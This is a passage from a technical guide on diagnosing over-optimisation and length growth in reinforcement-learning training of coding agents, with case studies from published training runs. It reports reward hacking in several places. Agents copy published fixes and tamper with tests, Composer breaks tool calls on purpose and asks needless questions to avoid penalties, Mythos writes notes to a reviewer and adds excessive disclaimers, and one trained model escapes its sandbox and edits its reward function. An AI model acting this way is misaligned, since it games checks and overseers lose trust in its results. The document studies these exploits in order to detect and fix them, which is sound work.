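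The second test groups attempts by length and compares success within each group, as Singhal and colleagues did for single answers. The comparison should only cover tasks of similar difficulty. If attempts of 20,000 to 40,000 tokens succeed less often at the late checkpoint than at an earlier one, the agent is achieving less with the same number of tokens. It hasn't necessarily lost any ability, because it may now use 30,000 tokens for repairs that used to take 15,000.

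The same analysis is useful for training attempts. *InfoPO* (2026) tracks the correlation between response length and reward, which is a convenient summary if the trainer computes it within each task. If longer attempts earn more training reward but do no better on the held-out measure, the reward probably favours length. If they earn no more training reward, the growth in length more likely comes from the loss function or from how the trainer handles truncated attempts.

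### Scoring a sample with stricter checks

The third test is to apply checks that were not used in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) rewarded coding models for passing a deliberately leaky evaluator and used a strict one only for auditing. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks true reward separately from the training reward. On a set of programming problems, up to 14 per cent of one 7-billion-parameter model's passing attempts involved cheating.

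A trainer should apply the strict checks to both checkpoints, because some passing work will fail them at any stage of training. The audit by Yao and colleagues refuted about a third of passing attempts by frontier agents, so a similar figure for the late checkpoint alone wouldn't show that training had made anything worse.

Suppose the trainers of the invented run recheck 200 passing training attempts from each checkpoint. If 20 per cent of the early passes and 30 per cent of the late ones fail the recheck, strict success has gone from 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.480 to 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.476. All of the gain in training reward would come from false passes, which is strong evidence of over-optimisation. The ten-point difference in failure rates is 2.3 standard errors, so a larger sample would be better.

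If the share stays at 20 per cent, strict success has risen from 0.48 to 0.54. In that case the agent has improved on its training tasks, and overfitting becomes a more likely reason for the flat held-out score.

One can test the grader for faults by running it on the reference solution, which should pass, and on an untouched repository, which should fail. Du and colleagues found that in about 2.5 per cent of the tasks they inspected, the grader wrongly applied the reference patch itself, so the result did not depend on the agent's work.

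### When the agent games the held-out measure

A policy can learn a shortcut in training and use it on held-out tasks too. Coding benchmarks built from old bugs are especially vulnerable to shortcuts because the fix is often public.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, the company behind an AI coding tool. An auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, seeing the task and the transcript but not the result. It judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In most of these, the model had found the merged change or the corrected file on the web, and in others it had searched the repository's history for the future commit that contained the fix.

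Cursor then reran the benchmark in a constrained environment. It replaced the repository's history with a single commit until scoring, and blocked network access except to approved package registries. Scores fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, and from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent for Opus 4.8.

For Opus 4.8, the audit implies about 400 successes with a retrieved fix, but the restrictions lowered the score by the equivalent of about 100 tasks, so the model could probably have solved many of those bugs unaided. The restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate research. For both reasons, the drop does not directly measure how often the model cheated.

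The comparison between model versions is more relevant to a training run. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard environment but by only 6.0 in the constrained one. A trainer comparing two checkpoints could overestimate progress in the same way. Jain also reports that the model tried to cheat more often when the prompt told it to work without stopping, so agents that learn to persist may be more likely to find leaks.

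A flat score can also hide a decline. Suppose the early and late checkpoints each had 260 held-out successes, but 10 of the early checkpoint's and 50 of the late checkpoint's depended on finding the published fix. The number of tasks the agent solved by itself would have fallen from 250 to 210, or from 50 to 42 per cent of the held-out tasks. Running both checkpoints in a sealed environment would reveal the fall.

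### Reading transcripts

Reading transcripts takes longer than checking scores, but it can show causes that are not visible in the scores. In the invented run, the best place to start is the 38 tasks that the early checkpoint solved and the late one didn't. Whoever reads the transcripts shouldn't know which checkpoint produced each one or whether the attempt passed, because knowing that a long attempt failed makes it look more wasteful.

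Repetition is easiest to spot in the commands, but text searches can find other patterns across thousands of attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues searched their web agent's responses using four families of search patterns, including ones for summaries of past steps and plans to retry. Both of these were associated with longer responses, while responses that matched none of the four families grew less during training. Someone still has to read a sample of the matches to judge whether the pattern helped.

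**Re-verification** is harder to judge because checking often helps. In one run that improved on held-out tasks, Du and colleagues found that the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6 to 98.1 per cent. The share of held-out attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4 to 3.0 per cent. A trainer can separate useful checking from waste by running the hidden tests on the repository as it stood after each edit and noting when they first passed. If the early checkpoint typically submits its solution 3,000 tokens after that point and the late one 15,000 tokens after it, much of the extra length comes after the code already passes the tests.

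If an agent repeats work mostly after its context is compacted, that suggests the harness is at fault and the cause is **lost history**. The policy is the more likely cause when the agent repeats work with the full history still in context.

### Rerunning with a larger limit

The last test, which takes the most compute, reruns both checkpoints on the same tasks with a higher token limit, such as 160,000. If the early checkpoint goes from 0.52 to 0.53 and the late one from 0.52 to 0.60, the late checkpoint had improved, but the old limit kept its score down. If both reach only 0.53, the late checkpoint's extra work isn't raising its score. If both reach 0.60, the old limit was too tight for the tasks, but the late checkpoint is no better than the early one.

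The early checkpoint is therefore an essential control. So are the tasks that never hit the old limit, because a looser limit can change how an agent behaves throughout an attempt. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* reports the results of rerunning some attempts with a looser step limit. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the overall share of correct final answers rose by only 1.71 percentage points, while the share of attempts that went over the evaluation budget rose from zero to 37.65 per cent. Most of the change was from short attempts with wrong answers to long attempts.

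A null result is harder to interpret if training used a tight limit. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with responses capped at 1,024 tokens. When they evaluated it with 16,384 tokens, every checkpoint scored below the untrained model on all five benchmarks. A policy trained under a tight limit may not use a larger one well, so a late checkpoint that gains nothing from the larger limit might still improve with further training at that limit. Including the untrained model in the rerun would reveal this kind of damage.

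Training and evaluation limits often differ. The coding agents in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) had limits of about 65,000 tokens and 60 turns in training, and twice the tokens and 150 turns in evaluation. In such a set-up, a high truncation rate in training doesn't show that the evaluation limit is too small.

### Putting the results together

| Test | Over-optimisation | Budget too small | Harness fault | Useful growth |
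|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal token budgets | Late checkpoint is worse at small budgets and no better at large ones | Late checkpoint's score is still climbing at the limit | A checkpoint no longer reproduces its own earlier score | Late checkpoint is ahead at the budget the agent will have in use |
| Attempts of similar length | Longer attempts earn more training reward but no more held-out success | Long attempts that finish do well, and most losses are truncated attempts | Failures cluster at one turn count, time or command | Longer attempts solve tasks that shorter ones don't |
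| Stricter or hidden checks | A growing share of passing work fails | Unfinished work passes many of the checks | The reference solution fails, or an untouched repository passes | Strict success rises |
| Transcripts | Agent exploits the checks, or keeps working to satisfy them after the task is done | Agent makes progress right up to the limit | Agent repeats work after losing its history, or gets no reply to valid commands | Extra reading and testing lead to better edits |
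| Larger limit | Late checkpoint gains no more than the early one | Late checkpoint gains much more than the early one | Attempts still stop at the old limit | Late checkpoint is ahead at both limits |

The first and last rows can't distinguish over-optimisation from growth that merely wastes tokens, such as growth caused by a biased loss. Diagnosing over-optimisation requires evidence that the extra work, or an exploit, earns training reward without improving the real result. The explanations can also overlap, since an agent may need a larger limit and be learning to cheat at the same time.

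Before the tests, the invented run is compatible with all four columns, as well as with saturation and overfitting. The tests can distinguish between cases whose original training curves are identical. If false passes rise from 20 to 30 per cent and a larger limit adds one point to each checkpoint, over-optimisation becomes the best explanation. If false passes stay at 20 per cent and the larger limit raises only the late checkpoint, to 0.60, the trainers should raise the limit and continue training.

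### Continue, repair, stop or roll back

Continuing training makes sense if the late checkpoint beats earlier ones on strict checks at a realistic budget, or if the flat stretch is too short for the evaluations to detect the expected gain. T1's score, for example, stayed level for 40 steps and then rose.

When the fault lies outside the policy, repairing the set-up and continuing training from the current checkpoint is enough. Such faults include a broken compaction trigger, a limit that cuts off good work, and crashed evaluations counted as failures. The same approach may also be enough for a biased loss, if the agent's longer attempts still work and a corrected loss can shorten them.

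**Stopping** is reasonable when the score is within the margin of error of its fitted ceiling and the other tests show no problems. The final checkpoint isn't necessarily the one to keep. *InfoPO* measures late decline as the best-to-final drop, which is the highest score in a run minus the last one, averaged over repeated runs. Noise alone usually produces some drop, so a sensible rule is to re-evaluate the top checkpoints on strict checks, at the limit the agent will have in use. Of those whose scores are within the noise of the best, the one to keep is the one that uses the least compute. In the invented run, that would be the early checkpoint if the larger limit doesn't help and the checkpoint's successes pass the strict checks.

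**Rolling back** is the better choice when the policy itself has learned something harmful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even when the task didn't mention one. It also added excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again. The report does not mention longer trajectories as a reason for the rollback.

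An experiment in the same post suggests that fixing the environments alone may not be enough, because habits learned from a faulty reward can spread to tasks without that fault. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree.

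Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint without fixing the cause may only repeat the failure. When runs with the GSPO loss diverged, Khatri and colleagues could recover their 8-billion-parameter models by restarting from a stable checkpoint, but a much larger model stayed unstable after repeated restarts.

*Long-MDR* combines the restart with a change of settings. It restarts training when entropy keeps falling and reward plateaus, a sign that the agent has stopped exploring. It restores the model and the optimiser's state from the last checkpoint before the collapse, then resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied choices. The validation score improved after the restart, but that evaluation allowed 75 turns, so the larger turn budget may explain some of the gain. Entropy is also a poor trigger by itself. Khatri and colleagues found nearly identical entropy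 curves in two runs with different batch sizes, although one did much better on outside benchmarks.

The checkpoint with the highest held-out score may be too late to restart from, because an exploit can spread while the score is still rising. Once trainers can recognise the exploit, they can search saved transcripts for its first appearance and restart from a checkpoint saved before then, if they have one.

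## Training runs where growth helped, hurt or did not occur

Few published reports include all the logs needed to diagnose over-optimisation properly, but several give enough figures to compare the length of an agent's attempts with the quality of its work. The T1 report, the most complete of these, describes a run in which longer attempts went with better results. It also contains evidence that some of the extra turns achieved nothing.

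### What T1's reward encouraged

Yang and colleagues rewarded the number of assertions an attempt passed, divided by 20, rather than the share it passed. An agent that passes 10 of 20 assertions on a hard task earns 0.5, while one that passes 2 of 4 on an easy task earns 0.1. Their method for generating tasks gave harder ones more assertions, each meant to represent a similar amount of work, so rewarding the share would have given both attempts 0.5 despite a large difference in progress. An earlier run with a pass/fail reward had peaked at 47.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the 49.4 per cent scored by the checkpoint T1 started from. That run also used different tasks and a different starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

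The median task has 4 assertions and the largest has about 35. Half of the tasks can therefore earn at most 0.2 each, excluding the few that lack a record of individual assertions. For the average reward to reach 0.35, the other half must earn an average of at least 0.5, which is at least about 70 per cent of the total reward. The training reward therefore mostly measures progress on tasks with many assertions. If the agent goes from passing 3 of 4 assertions to passing all 4, it solves a task it previously failed, but its reward rises by only 0.05.

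This may explain how the training reward stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 for the last 60 steps while the agent went on to solve more held-out tasks. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent was changing which assertions it passed more than how many. Plotting the share of training tasks fully solved would be a simple way to check this.

A reward like this also encourages the agent to keep going, because one more assertion adds 0.05 however many turns it takes. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues saw turn counts grow out of control. The only figure they give for this growth comes from a run with an additive length penalty, in which turns passed 50. For the 122-billion-parameter run, they switched length penalties off and monitored turn counts, which did not grow out of control. The same kind of reward can evidently produce runaway growth in one model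 and limited growth in another.

### Did the extra turns help T1?

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that T1 was not "length hacking", or lengthening its attempts without doing more useful work. First, both turns and tokens levelled off after about step 60. Second, their growth coincided with gains in reward and benchmark score, which they take as a sign that the extra turns were leading to more passed assertions. Compared side by side, the curves fit this explanation less neatly.

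| Steps | Turns and tokens | Training reward | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Rising from 10.4 turns and 11,500 tokens | Rising from 0.250 | 49.4% to 56.2% |
| 20–60 | Still rising | Reaches about 0.345 by step 50, then flat | 55.1–57.3% |
| 70–110 | Flat, near 21 turns and 18,000 tokens | Flat, at 0.34–0.36 | 61.8% at step 70, 64.0% at step 110 |

The flattening rules out runaway growth, but the added length could still be wasteful. If an agent learns to rerun the whole test suite twice before every submission, its attempts will get longer until the habit is established and then level off. Outside limits can also flatten the curve, such as the 3,600 seconds allowed for each attempt and the scheduler's cancellation of the slowest ones.

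The argument from timing fits the first 50 steps, when turns climbed and the average attempt went from passing five assertions to passing seven. It fits the held-out score much less well, because that score barely changed as turns rose from step 10 to step 60, then gained nearly eight points after turns had levelled off. The agent may have learned to keep working before it learned to use the extra turns well. Yang and colleagues point instead to the critic, since the largest gains came when its predictions were most accurate.

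Two other benchmarks suggest that the improvement was real. On the 100 tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard, reinforcement learning raised the share solved from 28.3 to 38.0 per cent. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which has 46 long tasks and gives partial credit, it raised the average score from 23.6 to 27.9. The Terminal-Bench Hard result is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the benchmark comes from the same paper as the method that generated T1's training tasks, and its tasks may resemble the training tasks.

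### Ninety-four turns per attempt

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, T1 used three times as many turns as the checkpoint it started from, which Tencent had already trained to imitate successful attempts. The benefit depended heavily on difficulty:

| Checkpoint | Average turns, all tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.1 | 100% | 56% | 20% |
| After imitation training | 31.5 | 100% | 58% | 30% |
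| T1, after reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 100% | 78% | 33% |

If about a third of the 89 tasks are in the Hard group, a gain of three points means solving one more task. Imitation training had raised the score on the same group by ten points, while the average number of turns over all tasks fell by about a quarter. Yang and colleagues don't report turns by difficulty, so some of T1's extra turns may have gone into the Medium tasks, where it improved most.

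They say that the averages can't show whether the extra turns helped on individual tasks, but that the failures show inefficient search. On six unsolved tasks they examined, T1 used between 164 and 473 turns before it ran out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40. The OpenAI model could do more in each turn because it had larger token limits and reasoned before acting, which T1 did not. Four more of T1's failures reached the 500-turn limit. If those were four of 89 attempts, they account for about 22 of the 94.4 turns in the average, which makes the average a poor guide to a typical attempt.

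The threefold difference in turns between T1 and the starting checkpoint may be exaggerated. In two case studies in the appendix, the starting checkpoint was limited to 100 turns and T1 to 500. If the same limits applied in the full evaluation, and one in ten of the starting checkpoint's attempts hit 100 turns but would otherwise have continued to 500, its average with a 500-turn limit would have been 71.5 turns. T1's attempts would then have been about a third longer instead of three times as long.

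The case studies show that length and quality can be only loosely related. One task was to build an old version of the graphics program POV-Ray whose usual download site no longer had the file. The starting checkpoint worked out that it was downloading a web page instead of the program and wrote that it should look elsewhere, but it kept trying the same approach. Each failed download added a page of text to its context, which overflowed 51 times. The harness, the software that runs the agent, replaced 50 of its 100 turns with placeholder messages. T1 found another copy and finished in 65 turns. The two agents issued almost the same number of commands, 92 and 86, so T1 succeeded by abandoning a bad approach rather than by searching more.

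On the other task, T1 took 44 turns to the starting checkpoint's 23 and met a requirement that the starting checkpoint missed. Both agents wrote a file that worked as both a Python and a C program, but the task asked for a single file, and the starting checkpoint left a compiled test program beside it. T1 deleted the test program, and spent many of its extra turns checking the directory it was about to submit. Yang and colleagues chose both examples from tasks that only T1 solved, so the examples don't show how often extra turns help.

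### What the T1 report leaves uncertain

The benchmark gains are good evidence that training improved the agent, but they don't show that it earned all of its training reward legitimately. The verifier ran inside the sandbox that the agent controlled, and nothing there would have detected tampering. Yang and colleagues relied on a language model to audit the tasks in advance for leaked tests, shortcuts, hidden requirements and weak verifiers. In one pass, the audit accepted 5,902 tasks, classed 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. The team then rewrote the instructions for 6,875 tasks and audited the tasks again. The first three counts add up to 15,000, the size of the final training pool, so repaired tasks may make up much of it. Rewriting an instruction can remove a hidden requirement, but it can't strengthen a test that checks too little. Stricter checks on a sample of passing training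 attempts would be more convincing than the audit.

Some of the report's figures also disagree, including several that another trainer might want to use for comparison.

| Quantity | Figures given |
|---|---|
| Turns per attempt at the end of training | 20.7 and 20.9 |
| Tokens per attempt at the end of training | 18,300 and 17,800 |
| T1's turn limit in evaluation | 60 and 500 |
| T1's context or input limit in evaluation | 96,000, 86,000 and 56,000 tokens |
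| Relative gain from reinforcement learning | 28.5% and 29.6% |

The differences at the end of training are too small to matter. The 500-turn limit applied when T1 averaged 94.4 turns. The correct relative gain is 29.6 per cent (14.6 points divided by 49.4). One passage gives T1's context limit as 56,000 tokens, but the appendix gives 56,000 for the starting checkpoint and 86,000 for T1. Another team therefore can't tell exactly which conditions produced the 94.4 turns. A smaller context would force the agent to summarise sooner and could change its turn count.

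### When agents forget what they have done

In the Tencent campaign where nearly every full summary failed, the number of turns rose from 22 to 30 as agents repeated work they had forgotten. A summary can fail because the context has too little room left for it. For example, if the context holds 84,000 tokens and the history fills 80,000, a request for a summary of up to 8,000 tokens will exceed the limit.

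More attempts ran out of time, but the run kept producing trajectories and rewards as usual. Yang and colleagues warn that training under these conditions can teach a policy to cope with a memory loss that better settings would have prevented. The rise of eight turns was close to the rise of about ten in the main T1 run, so a trainer with only the turn counts could not tell the run with a broken summary from the one with a better agent.

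### SWE-1.6: better scores and tiresome habits

*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was still in training in March 2026 at Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent and the Windsurf code editor. Cognition started from the same pre-trained model as for the earlier SWE-1.5 and had about a hundred times as much compute available for reinforcement learning. The preview scored 11 per cent higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-bench Pro. This seems to mean percentage points, since the news site AIgazine gives the scores as 51.7 and 40.1 per cent.

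The model learned to think for longer and take more turns, especially on hard problems, and its results kept improving throughout training. But when Cognition's staff used it in their own work, they found that it overthought problems, reasoned in loops and checked its work too much. It also preferred complex terminal commands to the simpler search tools it had. Those commands let it solve tasks faster, but they made its work harder to follow, and users might have to approve one every 10 to 20 seconds.

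The agent also tended to make tool calls one after another when it could have made them at once. Opening six files separately, for example, takes six turns instead of one. The agent reads the same text either way, so its turn count can rise without any further investigation. Sequential calls inflate the number of turns much more than the number of tokens, which is another reason to log the two separately.

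The longer attempts look worthwhile if the aim is to solve as many tasks as possible. But for people who have to work alongside the agent, training may already have gone too far in some respects, and SWE-bench Pro would not show this. Baronio and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks don't capture the experience of using a model. They give no counts of turns or tokens, so it is impossible to work out how many more the agent used for each additional solved task. They confirmed that no repository appeared in both the training tasks and the benchmark, but this would not stop an agent from looking up a published fix during the test.

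Cognition released the finished SWE-1.6 in April. The company's *Research* page describes it as optimised for intelligence and "model UX", the experience of using it. According to Cerebras, which supplies the hardware for the model's fastest service, Cognition repeated the post-training from scratch. The new version loops far less, makes parallel tool calls far more often, and relies more on its own tools than on terminal commands. Its benchmark performance was comparable to the preview's, according to *SWE 1.6*, a directory entry on There's AI For That.

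If these accounts are right, much of the preview's looping and checking was unnecessary for its score. Both repeat Cognition's own claims, though, and neither gives measurements or explains what the company changed in training, so we can't tell from the April model whether a length penalty, better tasks or some other change removed the unwanted habits.

### Longer work in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a coding agent whose self-checking became more thorough during training. Early on, the agent tended to make basic sanity checks or just reread its changes. Later checkpoints regularly ran unit tests and looked through the repository for evidence before editing. Microsoft AI presents this as a sign of growing ability, but supports the claim with selected excerpts instead of counts.

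The report doesn't provide a step-by-step record of average length, but it does explain how the training set-up affected length. Microsoft AI first limited responses to 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. This saved compute while the model was still too weak to benefit from long reasoning. Until the last stage, a penalty discouraged long responses according to the formula

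penalty = 0.25 × pass rate × response length / length limit.

An 8,000-token response to a problem that the model solves half the time incurs a penalty of 0.125 under the initial limit. The same response incurs a penalty of only about 0.016 under a limit of 64,000 tokens, and Microsoft AI removed the penalty at 128,000. Each increase in the limit gave the model more room and weakened the pressure to be brief. A jump in average length after such a change might have little to do with what the model had just learned, so the length plot should mark when each change was made.

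Microsoft AI found that as contexts became longer, the model began mixing words from other languages into its English reasoning. This coincided with larger differences between the probabilities computed by the training and inference systems, and eventually made training unstable. Rewarding consistent use of English and excluding very improbable words when sampling both helped. Neither change made the task reward stricter, so this looks more like instability than over-optimisation.

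Length also rose in the part of training devoted to helpfulness, but there the cause was bias in the grading. Microsoft AI used language models to judge answers against written criteria, and found that these judges tended to favour longer and more heavily styled answers. It then worked out a normal range of lengths for each kind of prompt and penalised answers that were longer or shorter than that. It penalised short answers too so that the model couldn't increase its reward by making every answer extremely short.

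### Higher rewards from shorter attempts

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, trained an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model on three problems at a time. The model had to answer them in order within a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. Every correct answer it finished earned credit, even if it ran out of tokens during the next one. Over 1,000 steps, the average share of problems it answered correctly rose from 0.142 to 0.509, while average response length fell 26.7 per cent, from 6,867 tokens to 5,034.

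There was no explicit penalty for length. Extra reasoning was costly only when it took space from another answer. Suppose spending more tokens on the opening problem raises the chance of solving it by 20 percentage points, but leaves no room for a later problem that the model would have solved 40 per cent of the time. The expected reward changes by

(0.20 − 0.40) / 3 = −0.067.

If the extra work doesn't displace another answer, the change is +0.067 instead. This may be why responses could grow slightly again near the end of the run while the reward was still rising.

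The model's responses became shorter, but its mathematical ability improved little. When Yang, Ma and colleagues gave it one problem at a time from nine benchmarks, its average score rose from 68.8 to only 69.7 per cent, while the average number of tokens it used fell by about 24 per cent. Scores on individual benchmarks varied, with a gain of 6.7 points on one year's AIME mathematics competition and a loss of the same size on the next year's. Most of the increase in training reward probably came from learning to fit more answers into the available space. Using fewer tokens is useful, but judging the model's progress by its training reward would greatly overestimate it.

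Search agents can also improve without longer attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The best run raised the model's average share of exactly correct answers across seven benchmarks from 9.2 to 35.2 per cent. Each attempt could take up to 10 turns and 8,192 tokens. Attempts rarely reached the turn limit, but early in training they often reached the token limit. The result goes against the expectation that reinforcement learning lengthens responses unless trainers intervene.

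The trainers chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they used to report its score, so 35.2 per cent is probably a little high, though it is still far above the starting score. The agent got no reward for being brief, but an attempt that ran out of tokens before answering had little or no chance of earning reward, so learning to finish would have helped on its own.

The scoring method could make it easier or harder for an agent to learn to finish before it is cut off. Jayadas and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing reward for exact answers with two that gave partial credit for matching words. If the reference answer is "Thames" and the agent writes "River Thames", it scores zero for an exact match but 0.67 for word overlap. Suppose another attempt is cut off while still searching. Both attempts score zero under the exact-match reward, but the finished one scores higher with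 partial credit. If each attempt has a 9.2 per cent chance of an exact match, about 62 per cent of groups of five will contain none, and the agent would learn nothing from those groups under the all-or-nothing reward. In runs of similar length, that reward led to the worst exact-match score of the three for every random seed.

These cases suggest that whether runs get longer or shorter depends partly on how the policy behaves at the start. T1's starting checkpoint often stopped before it had met all the requirements of a task, so working longer could earn more reward. The mathematics model tended to use too much of its shared budget on one problem, and the small search agent often ran out of tokens before answering, so both did better by reaching an answer sooner. A trainer therefore can't treat one growth rate as healthy for every run.

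### Exploits that need no extra length

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer coding model partly on rewards derived from real users' interactions and can release a new version about every five hours. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when a task looked likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward.

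When attempts with broken tool calls are discarded, a model can get a higher average reward by breaking a call than by trying the task. Suppose success is worth +1, failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. A model with a 30 per cent chance of success averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if it tries and 0 if it breaks the tool call. Trying is better only when the chance of success is above 50 per cent. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

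Leaving truncated attempts out of training can create the same incentive. An agent that expects to fail can avoid a penalty by running until it hits the limit, which would make attempts longer. It can also avoid the penalty with a broken tool call, which takes only one short message. The fault in both cases is that the agent can keep its failures out of the training data, but an increase in length would reveal only the first.

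Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the code edits it made, and asking the user to clarify a request let it put off a risky edit without being penalised for bad code. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed the model back towards editing. Cursor noticed the change by monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, and corrected the reward. Without that correction, the share would have fallen sharply.

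A question takes fewer tokens than a repair, so average length could easily have fallen as the agent asked more questions, and a trainer might have welcomed the drop as an efficiency gain. Feedback from real users did not prevent either exploit, because the flaws were in how Cursor turned that feedback into rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that users are still harder to fool than a fixed test because they will complain when an agent fails to do what they asked, but those complaints help only if they reach someone who can act on them.

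Microsoft AI's coding agents looked for published fixes during training, much as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's audit, and some tampered with the tests. Copying a known fix can take much less work than finding the bug. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, removed later commits from the repositories, and restored altered test files before scoring. It also used a language model to flag suspicious attempts, which people then reviewed. None of these checks depended on an attempt being unusually long.

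Longer attempts are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for over-optimisation. Composer's exploits let it avoid useful work without writing more, whereas T1 solved more held-out tasks after its attempts had roughly doubled in length. Growth is a good reason to investigate a run, but runs with steady or falling length need the same checks.

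## How to build an efficiency reward

Longer attempts take more time and money even when training is going well, so many trainers reward agents for using fewer resources. They usually subtract a penalty from the task reward, based on the resources the attempt used. They have to decide which resources and which attempts to penalise, how the penalty grows, and when in training to apply it.

### What a constant charge costs

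The simplest charge is a fixed amount λ per token. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, show why it lowers accuracy. If Acc(L) is the success rate at length L, the policy maximises

Acc(L) − λL.

Response length stops growing where Acc′(L) = λ, where one more token would add exactly as much to the success rate as the per-token penalty λ subtracts from the reward. Accuracy is still rising there, so any positive penalty stops the policy short of its best accuracy.

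The penalty per 1,000 tokens, λ, determines how far short of its maximum success rate the agent stops. Suppose an agent's chance of success after L thousand tokens is 0.70 × (1 − e^(−L/10)), which rises quickly and then levels off near 70 per cent. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent stops at about 19,500 tokens and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.001, it stops at about 42,500 tokens and succeeds 69 per cent of the time, and few evaluations could detect that one-point loss.

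The same condition helps in choosing λ, because it shows how many extra tokens or turns λ allows for each additional solved task. With a pass/fail reward, a penalty of 0.001 per 1,000 tokens cancels the reward for one solved task after a million tokens. T1 used about 430 extra turns for each additional benchmark task it solved, so a penalty above 1/430, or about 0.0023 per turn, would have exceeded the average reward those turns added. The last turns probably added less than the average, so a smaller penalty could have removed some of them too.

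### What to charge for

An agent can often avoid a penalty by shifting its work to something penalised less. For example, it can reason at greater length if the reward penalises only tool calls, or pack twenty commands into one script if the reward penalises only turns.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a length penalty designed for a coding agent whose users wait while it works. The penalty applies to a weighted sum of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns. If thinking tokens are weighted more heavily than tokens in a file edit, the agent can still reduce its penalty by reasoning in code comments. Cursor saw its model leave long chains of thought in comments and added behaviour rewards to address such problems, though the report doesn't link the comments to the length penalty.

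Kim and colleagues penalise FrogNano only for the tokens it writes. This avoids penalising the agent for a long test log it could not have foreseen, but it also lets the agent print a whole file with no greater penalty than for printing ten lines.

A token penalty also gives an agent little reason to make several tool calls in one turn. FrogNano made parallel calls only 1.71 per cent of the time, less often than some of its earlier checkpoints. When Kim and colleagues trained it further on attempts with several calls per turn, its average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6, and its score on SWE-bench Verified fell by about two points. Cursor, which penalises turns as well as tokens, reports that its penalty led Composer 2 to make calls in parallel.

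Users notice elapsed time, but it varies with server load. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026) describes a steadier substitute that Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5, a model that can hand parts of a task to sub-agents working in parallel. Moonshot counts "critical steps" by taking the sub-agent with the most steps at each stage and adding up those step counts across stages. If three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 20 steps in one stage, the stage counts as 20, but splitting the same work evenly would reduce that to 10.

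Rewarding parallel work directly is riskier. Moonshot also rewarded the model for creating sub-agents, and had to add a reward for finished subtasks because the model could otherwise get the first reward by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do.

An efficiency reward can also penalise only some tokens. Liu, Cao and colleagues use a small language model to rate how much each token matters, and penalise correct answers only for the unimportant ones. In 100 samples, people agreed with about 80 per cent of the model's "important" labels, and the model found 92 per cent of the tokens they considered important. But the unimportant tokens are mostly fillers and linking words such as "and". A coding agent wastes more by rerunning a test suite, and the penalty might miss this because every token in that command could look important.

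### Whom to charge

Penalising failed attempts for their length can teach an agent to give up. Suppose four attempts at a hard task all fail, after 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 tokens. Without a length penalty, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. With a constant penalty per token, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update most strongly reinforces the attempt that gave up first. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion.

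The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds and the rewards differ only slightly in length. Cursor avoids this by not dividing by the standard deviation. Kim and colleagues do divide by it, but they first discard any group whose attempts all succeed or all fail, so the length penalty never affects those groups. As a result, FrogNano isn't trained to be brief on tasks it always solves, where shortening is probably safest. This matters little, because they choose tasks that the current policy solves only some of the time.

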